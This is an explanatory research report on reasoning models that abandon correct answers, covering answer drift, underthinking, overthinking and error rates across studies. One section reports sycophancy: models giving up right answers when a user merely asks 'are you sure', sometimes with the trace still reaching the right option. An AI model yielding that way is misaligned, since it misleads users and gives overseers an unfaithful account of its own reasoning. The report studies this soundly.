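# Second-guessing and premature abandonment of correct lines in reasoning models

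## What does it mean for a reasoning model to second-guess itself or give up a line too soon?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own working. A conventional model usually answers a mathematics problem with one short solution, whereas a reasoning model tries a method, checks the result, and perhaps tries another method before committing to an answer.

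Longer reasoning generally improves accuracy, but it also allows two kinds of failure. Sometimes a model reaches the right answer, keeps writing, and overturns it. Other times it starts a method that would have worked, abandons it partway, and ends with something worse. Researchers call the second failure underthinking. The first has no settled name, though some call it "answer drift". This report uses words like "doubt" and "second-guess" to describe patterns in the text, without assuming that a model feels unsure.

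### What a trace looks like and where it comes from

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept its traces hidden. Outsiders could first read the full traces of a highly capable model in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined 400 of its traces in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found a regular structure. The model restates the problem and what it has to find, then breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer, usually in the longest stretch of the trace. It then reconsiders in several rounds, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before briefly declaring confidence and giving its answer. Traces for different kinds of task differ mostly in the number and length of these rounds.

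One of their examples is a primary-school question: if a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, how many bolts does it take in all? In the trace, the model reaches 3 almost at once. It then checks whether "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fibre, concludes that it does not, repeats the check in slightly different words, and gives 3 as its answer.

Training produces this style in two steps. The model first learns to imitate long worked traces that its developers have collected. It then goes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of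 Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe.

The imitation step is not strictly necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer throughout, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. R1 itself was trained in more stages. DeepSeek first trained it to imitate a few thousand curated traces and then applied reinforcement learning. They then started again from the base model, trained it on about 800,000 examples, and applied more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the large model's output to train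 smaller "distilled" models, which later studies use often because they take little compute to run.

Marjanović and colleagues note that R1's human-sounding habits may owe much to the data its developers selected and corrected. They also observe that R1's traces keep re-examining points just after expressing confidence in them, which is not what careful self-monitoring looks like. A phrase like "Wait, let me make sure" may therefore reflect a learned style as much as a problem in the reasoning.

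### Two traces on one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. The answer is 41. In the invented trace below, the model finds this answer and then abandons it.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100, and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. Those six appear in both counts, so I remove them twice: 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. Let me check. 33 − 6 = 27, 20 − 6 = 14, and 27 + 14 = 41. Wait. The rule for "or" subtracts the overlap once, not twice. So the count is 53 − 6 = 47.

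The model then answers 47. The rule it recalled is valid, but it applies to a different question, because it counts the numbers divisible by 3 or 5 *or both*.

A *candidate answer* is any point in a trace where the model states an answer to the question. This trace has three: 41, 41 again, and 47. The 33 and the 27 do not count because they are not answers to the question. A *reflection* is the text between one candidate answer and the next, or between the last one and the final answer. Both definitions follow Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), whose paper *First Try Matters* sorts reflections by what happens to the correctness of the answer. The first reflection in this trace confirms 41. The second is a *right-to-wrong flip*, in which an incorrect candidate answer replaces a correct one. Going back over an answer is not in itself a fault, since the same sort of text would have produced a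 *wrong-to-right flip*, and looked like good practice, if the trace had begun with 47 and moved to 41.

Now the other failure, on the same question.

> The pattern repeats every 15 numbers. From 1 to 15 the ones that count are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, so there are six in each block. Alternatively, I could use proportions: a third of the numbers are multiples of 3 and a fifth are multiples of 5. But the overlap makes that messy. Alternatively, I could just list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 18, 20, 21... That will take a long time. It looks like roughly half of the numbers. I'll go with 50.

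A *thought* is a stretch of a trace that follows one approach, and a *thought switch* is a point where the model leaves one approach for another. This trace has three thoughts and two switches, both of which happen to start with "Alternatively". The first thought was sound, but the model abandoned it two short steps from the answer and ended up guessing. The remaining steps were to count 36 numbers in the six full blocks up to 90, then add 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 for a total of 41.

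The important difference is that only the first trace reached a right answer. Cutting it off after the first 41 would have preserved that answer. Cutting the second trace short would not help, because the model needed to do more work on its first idea. The two failures also require different evidence. Anyone with the answer key can spot a right-to-wrong flip by comparing each candidate answer with the key. To call the second trace a case of underthinking, somebody has to judge that an unfinished method *would have* succeeded, which is a claim about a trace the model never wrote.

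Recent papers define both failures formally. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists the candidate answers in a trace in order as $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_K$ and writes $a^*$ for the true answer. The trace shows answer drift if some earlier answer $\hat a_i$ equals $a^*$ but the final answer $\hat a_K$ does not. A trace that flips from right to wrong and later recovers does not qualify. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a sequence of thoughts $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and calls a thought $T_i$ promising if it can lead to a correct answer. A model underthinks when it switches from a promising thought $T_i$ to $T_{i+1}$, although carrying $T_i$ through to the end would have given a correct answer.

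The definition applies only when the abandoned line was "promising". Dropping a hopeless method is sensible, and a model that runs through ten hopeless methods has a different problem, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a lack of understanding. The definition also doesn't require a wrong final answer, because a model may leave a good line and still reach the correct answer by another, losing only time.

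A single real trace can show both patterns. Marjanović and colleagues print parts of a trace about seating eight people at a round table when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is right. It then tries fixing Pierre's seat and gets 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It goes back and forth between the two, starts on a half-remembered formula, gives that up within a sentence or so, and later produces 480. When R1 switches methods, it also overturns its right answer, because the new method gives a wrong number. Lee and colleagues describe competition problems on which a model found the solution, went on to try other approaches, and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer.

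### Wasted length, and giving way to a user

Much of what models write after reaching a right answer does no harm beyond adding to the cost of the response. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this waste overthinking. In its main example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, is asked what 2 plus 3 makes. The response contains 13 solutions, all reaching 5, and the first takes up 39 of the 901 tokens. Across three sets of mathematics problems, when a response by QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 contained the right answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. The robe trace is also an example of overthinking in this sense.

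Overthinking and second-guessing both begin when a model reaches a right answer and keeps writing. They differ only in the outcome. If the model in the invented trace had checked 41 five more times and stopped, that would have been overthinking, and the extra checks would have been wasted. Instead, a check produced 47, so the result was an error, which makes it second-guessing. Underthinking is less similar to either, and its name is slightly misleading, because an underthinking trace can be extremely long while spending little text on any one thought.

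The meanings of these terms overlap in the literature. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses "overthinking" narrowly, for tokens that bring little or no gain. Lee and colleagues also use it for reflection that leads to a wrong answer, and Hu and colleagues include even the abandonment of promising lines. A paper on reducing "overthinking" may therefore be about saving tokens, improving accuracy, or both. Here the word means wasted length that leaves the answer unchanged.

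Models also drop right answers when a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and the pressure comes from the user after the model has already replied. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged reasoning models over eight rounds per question and compared the trace with the reply each time. In one exchange, about where in the throat tonsillar tissue lies, the user asks only whether the model is sure. The new trace again reaches the correct option, C, but the model answers D. For Qwen3-32B, about half of all first changes from right to wrong on two multiple-choice sets had this form. Because the trace still reached the right answer, nothing in it resembles second-guessing. In the other half, the trace no longer ended on the right answer either, so those cases are closer to a right-to-wrong flip with an external trigger.

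More reasoning seems to reduce yielding. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave up a right answer on 12.0% of general-knowledge questions with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight newer models with reasoning off. On hard logic puzzles, the models adopted a user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% about puzzles they could not, so most of this yielding came from models with no sound answer to defend. When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, ran at maximum reasoning effort, neither gave in on any reasoning item. That result covers only two models and one family of tasks, but it is a good reason to keep yielding separate from a failure that arises inside long reasoning. The term "self-doubt" can blur this distinction, because *Consistency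 of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses it for models that drop a correct answer after a user's simple question, not for anything they do unprompted.

### From self-correction to underthinking

The concern that models can make their answers worse by reviewing them predates reasoning models. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could improve their answers by reviewing them and answering again. Without outside information about which answers were wrong, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. When the experimenters used the answer key to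 stop the review once an answer was right, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%, so the damage came from revising answers that were already correct.

Reviewing an answer on instruction differs slightly from second-guessing in the sense used here, because the instruction hints that something may be wrong, much like a user asking "Are you sure?" *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry when users challenge an answer without giving a reason, with models abandoning right answers but not correcting wrong ones. The hint cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the 2023 tests, telling GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 that their answers might be either correct or incorrect did not fix the problem.

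Reasoning models review their work without being asked, which changed what researchers studied. The first complaint, made in the overthinking paper by Chen and colleagues in December 2024, was that the models used too much computation. A month later, Wang and colleagues, a team from the same laboratory (Tencent AI Lab) with many of the same members, studied hard problems and found something like the reverse. Models switched between approaches without finishing any, which the team named underthinking. Their main example is a QwQ trace of 25 thoughts in which the first was sound but the final answer was a guess.

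These founding studies tested old models. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 were not trained in long reasoning, and QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 belong to the first generation of models that were. Research on both failures has since moved to newer open-weight models, mostly small ones. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues worked mainly with a 4-billion-parameter model, and that October Peng and colleagues used Qwen3 and distilled R1 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the problems are still mathematical, largely because candidate answers in mathematics are easy to find and grade.

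## How often does reflection turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Reflection rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the most direct measurements so far, between 1% and 4% of traces have the right answer early on and finish with a wrong one. Reflection also corrects wrong answers, so its net effect depends on how many it corrects. It is less likely to help a model that is nearly always right, because few of that model's answers need correcting and many could be made wrong.

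### Gains, losses and the break-even point

Let $a$ be the share of questions on which a model's first answer is right. The corruption rate $c$ is the share of those right answers that end up wrong, and the repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong first answers that end up right. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-c) + (1-a)r.$$

The first term covers the right answers that survive reflection, and the second covers the wrong ones that reflection fixes. Subtracting $a$ leaves the net gain, $(1-a)r - ac$, so reflection raises accuracy only when $a$ is below $r/(r+c)$.

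In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed for this formula. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to write a draft solution, then a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then a final answer, which can be "I don't know". In one of their examples, a shop sells a third of its 120 apples in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. In the draft, the model takes the quarter from 120 and gets 50 apples left. In the reflection, it notes that the quarter should come from the remaining 80, and its final answer is 60.

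The test covered 3,220 questions from benchmarks that were half mathematical and half commonsense. Nineteen drafts had no readable answer. Of the 2,454 drafts that were right, 22 ended wrong, so $c$ was 0.9%. Of the 747 that were wrong, 82 ended right, so $r$ was 11.0%. These flips alone added a net 60 right answers, a gain of about 1.9 points.

If both rates stay the same but the model starts out right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 questions it changes about 8.5 of its 950 right answers to wrong ones and corrects about 5.5 of its 50 wrong answers. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, even though the model is still twelve times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to abandon a given right one. At these rates, gains and losses balance when first-answer accuracy is about 92%.

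The gain of 1.9 points is also slightly overstated, because another 33 right drafts ended as "I don't know". Counting those as losses raises $c$ to 2.2%, shrinks the gain to 0.8 points and lowers the break-even point to about 83%. Somebody who much prefers a refusal to a wrong answer may not want to count them this way, since 210 wrong drafts also ended as refusals. When the researchers trained versions with two or three rounds of reflection, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and then 77.9%. Extra refusals explain some but not all of that drop.

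REIN's reflections are short, and its whole response is far shorter than a typical R1 trace, so its rates are more useful for illustrating the formula than for predicting how a long-reasoning model will behave. But the formula helps explain an older result. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% in the 2023 self-correction tests, so it must have changed at least 6.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it corrected any wrong answers.

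Outside feedback changes the rates. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a system that reviews traces, flags suspicious ones and has the model retry them with detailed feedback. The retries fixed 48.7% of 372 flagged wrong answers and spoiled 3.6% of 505 flagged right ones, a net gain of about 18.6 points on the flagged traces. Retrying would break even if about 93% of the flagged answers were already right. That is almost the same threshold as REIN's, because the repair and corruption rates are both about four times as high. The gain is much larger than REIN's mainly because both rates are higher and only 57.6% of the flagged answers were initially right. Another 1,031 right answers weren't flagged, so the model never retried them and couldn't spoil them.

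In real data, $c$ and $r$ change as $a$ changes, so this doesn't show that a model at 95% must lose accuracy by reflecting.

### Most reflections leave the answer alone

Kang and colleagues did a much larger count on models that write long traces, collecting 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems and four at each of 83 problems from the AMC, an easier school competition. It also made one attempt at each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench and 500 from MATH-500, which ranges from easy to fairly hard.

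A language model then located every candidate answer and a program checked it against the key. This sorted the reflections between candidate answers into five types:

- a right answer stays right;
- a wrong answer stays exactly as it was;
- a wrong answer gives way to a different wrong answer;
- a wrong answer gives way to the right one;
- a right answer gives way to a wrong one.

More than 90% of reflections were of the first two types, which leave the answer unchanged. Repairs usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found a similar pattern using a different method. Its five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one.

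A net gain shows which kind of flip was more common but not how common either kind was. Each wrong-to-right flip (a repair) adds one right answer and each right-to-wrong flip (a loss) removes one, so a gain of 2 points could come from 2 repairs and no losses per 100 traces, or from 12 repairs and 10 losses. Kang and colleagues plot the right-to-wrong share but don't tabulate it, though their tables help narrow it down. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain. Its 3,427 traces contain roughly 17,200 candidate answers, with about 13,700 reflections between consecutive candidates. It had about 113 more right answers at the end than at first, so repairs exceeded losses by about 0.8% of reflections. If repairs made up 2% of reflections, losses made up about 1.2%, or some 160 flips, and a lower repair rate would mean a lower loss rate.

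Accuracy rose between the first and final answer in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed level in two and fell in three. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3% to 52.1% on AIME 2024. The other two falls were on AMC problems and started from high accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, went from 96.4% to 95.8%, and a small model distilled from it went from 92.8% to 90.7%.

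MATH-500 is a clear counterexample to the break-even rule, though those two falls seem to fit it. DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy there rose from 95.2% to 98.4%. Only 4.8% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have corrected at least two-thirds of them to gain 3.2 points. That repair rate is several times REIN's, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes on fairly easy problems are mostly slips that it will catch when it rechecks its work.

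Some of the apparent benefit of reflection could also come from errors in extracting the candidate answers. If the first candidate is extracted incorrectly, the trace appears to begin with a wrong answer and then repair it. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted candidates and judged about 94% of the extractions correct. Averaged over the eight models, the gain was 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on AIME 2025, where every answer is a whole number. It was 3.8 on MATH-500 and 6.0 on Olympiad Bench, where many answers are expressions and probably harder to extract correctly. A difference of a few points is small enough for these errors to matter.

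### Rates by model and difficulty

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) give the most direct evidence on right-to-wrong rates. They paused a copy of each trace every 512 tokens and made the model answer immediately, rather than searching the trace for stated answers. The original trace continued undisturbed. They counted a trace as a loss if an immediate answer was right at any point in the first 2,048 tokens but the final answer was wrong.

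| Model | Problems | Traces with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500, levels 3–5 | 3.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500, levels 4–5 | 3.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500, levels 4–5 | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | MATH-500, levels 3–5 | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Olympiad Bench | 3.8% |

The model is probably more likely to lose a right answer on harder problems, although difficulty seems to make almost no difference in the table. That is partly because the table counts losses as a share of all traces, and fewer Olympiad Bench traces had a right answer to lose. The model finished with the right answer on only 48.8% of them and lost a right answer on another 3.8%, so at most 52.6% can have been right early on. At least 7% of those early right answers were therefore lost, compared with about 4% on MATH-500. The Olympiad Bench estimate is based on only about 14 traces.

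Zhou, Rong and Lin also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring the corruption rate. They took every trace from the 1.5B model that was right at an early checkpoint, went back to the first checkpoint where it was right, and had the model continue from there four more times. This gave them 379 starting points, chosen without regard to how the original trace ended. On average, the new continuations were right 3.6 percentage points less often than the answers at those starting points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2.

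The losses behind that average came mostly from a small group of problems. At 348 of the 379 starting points, all four continuations kept the right answer. In a larger set of repeated runs, ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of all losses. For the 12 starting points whose original trace had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% for all the others.

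The total damage to accuracy is limited. Using the answer key to stop each trace at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model. These are small models, and the main runs cut traces off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A longer limit made little difference for the 1.5B model. When it could write up to 16,384 tokens, the loss rate was 3.3%, against 2.5% for the same traces cut at 4,096.

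Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much higher rates for models that reason about images. They also made the model answer from partial traces, but after every line and before it had written any reasoning. They counted a case of "harmful overthinking" if any of these answers was right and the final one was wrong. The rate was 3.9% of all questions for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems.

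Much of that gap could come from the number of chances to be right. R1-VL's traces on MathVision averaged 45 lines, so the researchers tested about 46 answers per trace, and one lucky guess was enough for a trace to count as having reached the right answer. DualMind-VLM's traces on AI2D averaged fewer than four lines. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck because the rate was higher on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. That rules out guessing as the only explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a model that had solved the problem from one that passed through the right number on its way to something else. Testing more often had a milder effect for Zhou, Rong and Lin, who found seven losses instead of five in the same 240 traces.

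### What happens when researchers force another look

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to study revisions inside ordinary traces but found it hard to separate the first solution from what followed, so they forced new revisions instead. After a model finished an AIME problem, they deleted its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability as the next word, and let it continue. They repeated this up to 40 times on 90 problems.

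None of the five models turned wrong answers into right ones more than 10% of the time. QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and their accuracy fell steadily. The 14B and 32B distillations and LIMO, another open reasoning model, improved during the early rounds. After about ten rounds, their accuracy fluctuated without improving further.

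The falls in accuracy are striking because these problems were hard for the models. The 1.5B distillation got only about a quarter of them right, or one right answer for every three wrong ones. By the break-even condition, reflection then lowers accuracy only if the corruption rate is more than about three times the repair rate. In REIN, the corruption rate was about a twelfth of the repair rate.

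The models failed to repair wrong answers in different ways. The 32B distillation kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time and the 14B one 70% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, but its repair rate was below 10%, like the other models', so when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was usually wrong too.

Forced revision is a harsher test than ordinary reflection because the model would otherwise have stopped. An added "Wait" may also hint that the answer is wrong, which was also a concern with the 2023 review prompts. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that repeatedly adding "Wait" can make a model oscillate between solutions, and distinguishes this from the longer reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a model is forced to continue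 than of how often it abandons a right answer unprompted.

### One set of flips, four different rates

Suppose a model writes 100 traces, each with five candidate answers and so with four reflections between them. It starts with the right answer in 80 of them. In four of those 80 it switches to a wrong answer and stays there, and nothing else changes, so 24 traces end wrong. The right-to-wrong rate is then:

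- 1% of reflections (4 out of 400);
- 4% of traces (4 out of 100);
- 5% of initially right answers (4 out of 80);
- 17% of wrong final answers (4 out of 24).

All four rates appear in the literature, and only the third can go into the accuracy formula as $c$.

| Source | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | each change from a right candidate answer to a wrong one | all reflections between candidates |
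| Zhou, Rong and Lin | right when stopped early, wrong at the end | all traces |
| Caldarella and colleagues | right when stopped at any line, wrong at the end | all questions |
| Huang and colleagues, *REIN* | right draft, wrong final answer | right drafts |

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses GPT-5 to sort traces with wrong final answers by type of error. One type is a trace that finds the right answer but does not commit to it. Because this type is measured as a share of all failures, its share can rise when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds, even if the model abandons no more right answers than before.

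Rates per reflection are also hard to compare because the number of reflections varies a lot. In the data from Kang and colleagues, models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.9 on AIME 2024. If it lost right answers in the same share of traces on both, its rate per reflection would look almost three times lower on MATH-500, only because those traces contained more harmless reflections.

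Rescaling also can't convert one rate into another, because a trace can flip more than once. If a trace goes from right to wrong and back to right, a count of reflections includes a right-to-wrong flip, but a count of traces includes no loss. A trace that goes from wrong to right to wrong fits Lee and colleagues' definition of answer drift, but it does not affect $c$, because its first answer was wrong. A higher token limit might also have rescued some of the traces Lee and colleagues describe that ended without a final answer.

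### Why accuracy can fall with length when answers don't get worse

Accuracy can drop as reasoning traces get longer even if the model never changes an answer. Many papers use such a drop to argue against long reasoning. For example, if three of four traces are right and two of the right ones finish early, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50% without any answer changing.

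Zhou, Rong and Lin separated the two effects by following the same traces from one length to the next. For the 7B model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of finished traces, which were mostly right, lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. In all six models they tested, every drop in accuracy came from the change in which traces remained. The evidence is weaker beyond 4,096 tokens, where the continuing traces improved by 7.9 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8.

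Comparing traces on the same question removes only some of this bias. Zeng and colleagues found that wrong solutions were longer on average than right solutions to the same problem. The extra reasoning may have caused the errors, or the model may have written more on attempts where it got stuck. In the data from Zhou, Rong and Lin, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own, so traces that hit the token limit produced most of the decline.

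Counting flips avoids this problem, provided that the counts are consistent with the reported accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports flips for a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on 60 AIME problems. After 12,000 tokens, its table shows 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, a net loss of 55 right answers. But accuracy at 12,000 tokens was 55.8%, or about 33 problems, so the model did not have 55 right answers to lose. The paper also reports that accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem, between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens.

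The paper notes that one problem can flip several times, but this does not resolve the conflict. Repeated flips on the same problem cancel out, so wrong-to-right flips minus right-to-wrong flips must still equal the change in the number of right answers. The right-to-wrong count also moves in the wrong direction. The table is supposed to count all flips from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the count should shrink as the starting length rises and reach zero at 16,000, but it climbs from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. The columns therefore can't show the flips that the paper describes, and its claim that right-to-wrong flips begin to outnumber wrong-to-right flips at about 7,000 tokens depends on these counts.

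## Why does a model doubt an answer it has right?

Researchers can often see in the trace how a model lost a right answer, whether through a miscount, an error in a second method, or a new reading of the question. They know much less about why the model went back to the answer at all. Experiments support two triggers. Models express doubt after text that doesn't fit the rest of the trace, and they recheck for longer when the answer they worked out is far from their first guess. Usually the model keeps the right answer despite the doubt.

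### How a right answer gets lost

When a model reviews a correct answer, it can find an error that isn't there. In an example from Caldarella and colleagues, a model correctly counts 6 bricks in a picture. It then wrongly writes that two bricks are missing on the right side and changes its answer to 5. Its later arithmetic is consistent, so the wrong answer comes entirely from the false observation.

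In other cases the extra working contains a simple mistake. One of the image models correctly finds an angle of 65°, then goes on to calculate that 2x is 23° and concludes that x is 61°. Text-only models make similar mistakes when they try a second method, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the round-table problem. Comparing two methods is a good check only if the model then works out which one is wrong, which R1 never did.

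A model can also change the question it is answering. In the robe trace, R1 considers another meaning for "half that much" and rejects it, which does no harm. A changed question may also explain the error in Caldarella and colleagues' food-web example. The model correctly answers that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switches to herring, although its own explanation has herring increasing. Herring would be a sensible answer if the question asked what would increase, so the model may have lost track of what it had to find. The researchers class the case simply as a logical error.

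Another language model labelled the errors in 4,842 cases where a model had reached the right answer and then lost it. It compared the last point at which the answer was right with the finished trace, then classed the error as visual, logical or computational. Across 30 pairings of a model with a benchmark, computational errors were never the largest group and never exceeded 21% of losses. Visual errors, in which the model misread a picture, accounted for up to 74%, and logical errors for up to 71%.

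These shares are weaker evidence about doubt than they seem, because some of the losses probably began with a lucky guess. If the model guessed correctly and then reasoned badly, it produced an ordinary wrong solution and never had a worked answer to doubt.

Zhou and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, read 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter R1 model changed a right answer to a wrong one on AIME problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered its right answer and rejected it. In 16, it made a mistake while trying another valid method. In the remaining 10, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

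That would make explicit second-guessing the main way models come to abandon correct answers in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. The researchers added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early, which encourages it to reconsider. The paper's flip counts are also inconsistent with its accuracy figures, and at least one of its examples looks wrong. In that example, the model abandons 220, which is supposedly the right answer to "AIME 2024 Problem 7", but the answers to Problem 7 on the two 2024 AIME exams were 540 and 699.

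### A wrong first guess

A model might also return to an answer because it looks wrong, even though no step in the working does. People do this when a result seems too simple for a hard problem or isn't the one they remember. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models do something similar, forming a rough guess from the question alone and rechecking their work when the answer they reach conflicts with that guess.

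Researchers measured each model's guess by making it skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They compared these guesses with the answer the model reached by reasoning. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1's guess was about 20. Its reasoning reached the correct answer, 211, but the model then rechecked it at length.

The researchers tested three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024. Traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger gaps between the model's guess and its worked answer. The models took about as long to reach a first answer whether the gap was large or small, so most of the extra length came afterwards. This makes it less likely that question difficulty alone explains both the worse guesses and the longer traces.

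In a causal test, deleting the question from the input as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached its first answer made the model write 31% to 53% less from that point on, and its accuracy hardly changed. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a separate experiment, training the model towards wrong guesses increased overthinking, and training it towards right ones reduced it.

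Deleting the question weakens the first guess, but it also prevents the model from rereading the wording, so the traces might be shorter because the model had fewer chances to reinterpret the question. The experiment also measured trace length, not how many correct answers the model abandoned. Accuracy stayed level when a third to a half of the rechecking disappeared, so that rechecking must have been harmless on balance.

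There is less evidence on whether models doubt answers because they seem too simple. Neither Caldarella and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues have a category for this. The gap that Dang and colleagues measure can't be used to distinguish an answer that looks too easy from one that is merely unexpected.

### Doubt is much more common than loss

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) classifies nearly 60% of cases on MATH-500 as repeated checking of things that are already correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that models lost a correct answer in only a few percent of traces on that set, so most expressions of doubt must leave the answer unchanged.

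The word "wait" can also serve different purposes at different points in a trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the right answer through a trace and finds that it often jumps suddenly. A "wait" before the jump tends to introduce a revision, while a later one tends to introduce a recheck of a decision the model has already made.

Checking an answer after reaching it rarely adds much. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), these checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, all by fixing their format. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest how a routine check can hurt. Repeating the same reasoning is unlikely to expose a real mistake, and each repetition could introduce a new one.

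Wrong traces contain more backtracking than right ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), backtracking was about five times as frequent near the end of wrong AIME 2024 traces as near the end of right ones. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the errors, because a stuck model will also change course more often. Backtracking typically began earlier in the right traces, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000, so it is not a bad sign in itself.

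### What happens when researchers edit a trace

To separate cause from effect, researchers can change a trace and see what the model does next. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine open-weight models and almost three million continuations.

They started with 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, plus 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits:

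- a correct step written by another model;
- a paraphrase of everything up to the cut;
- random characters;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia;
- a wrong reasoning step;
- a false mathematical fact;
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

The same model then continued the edited trace eight times. It passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

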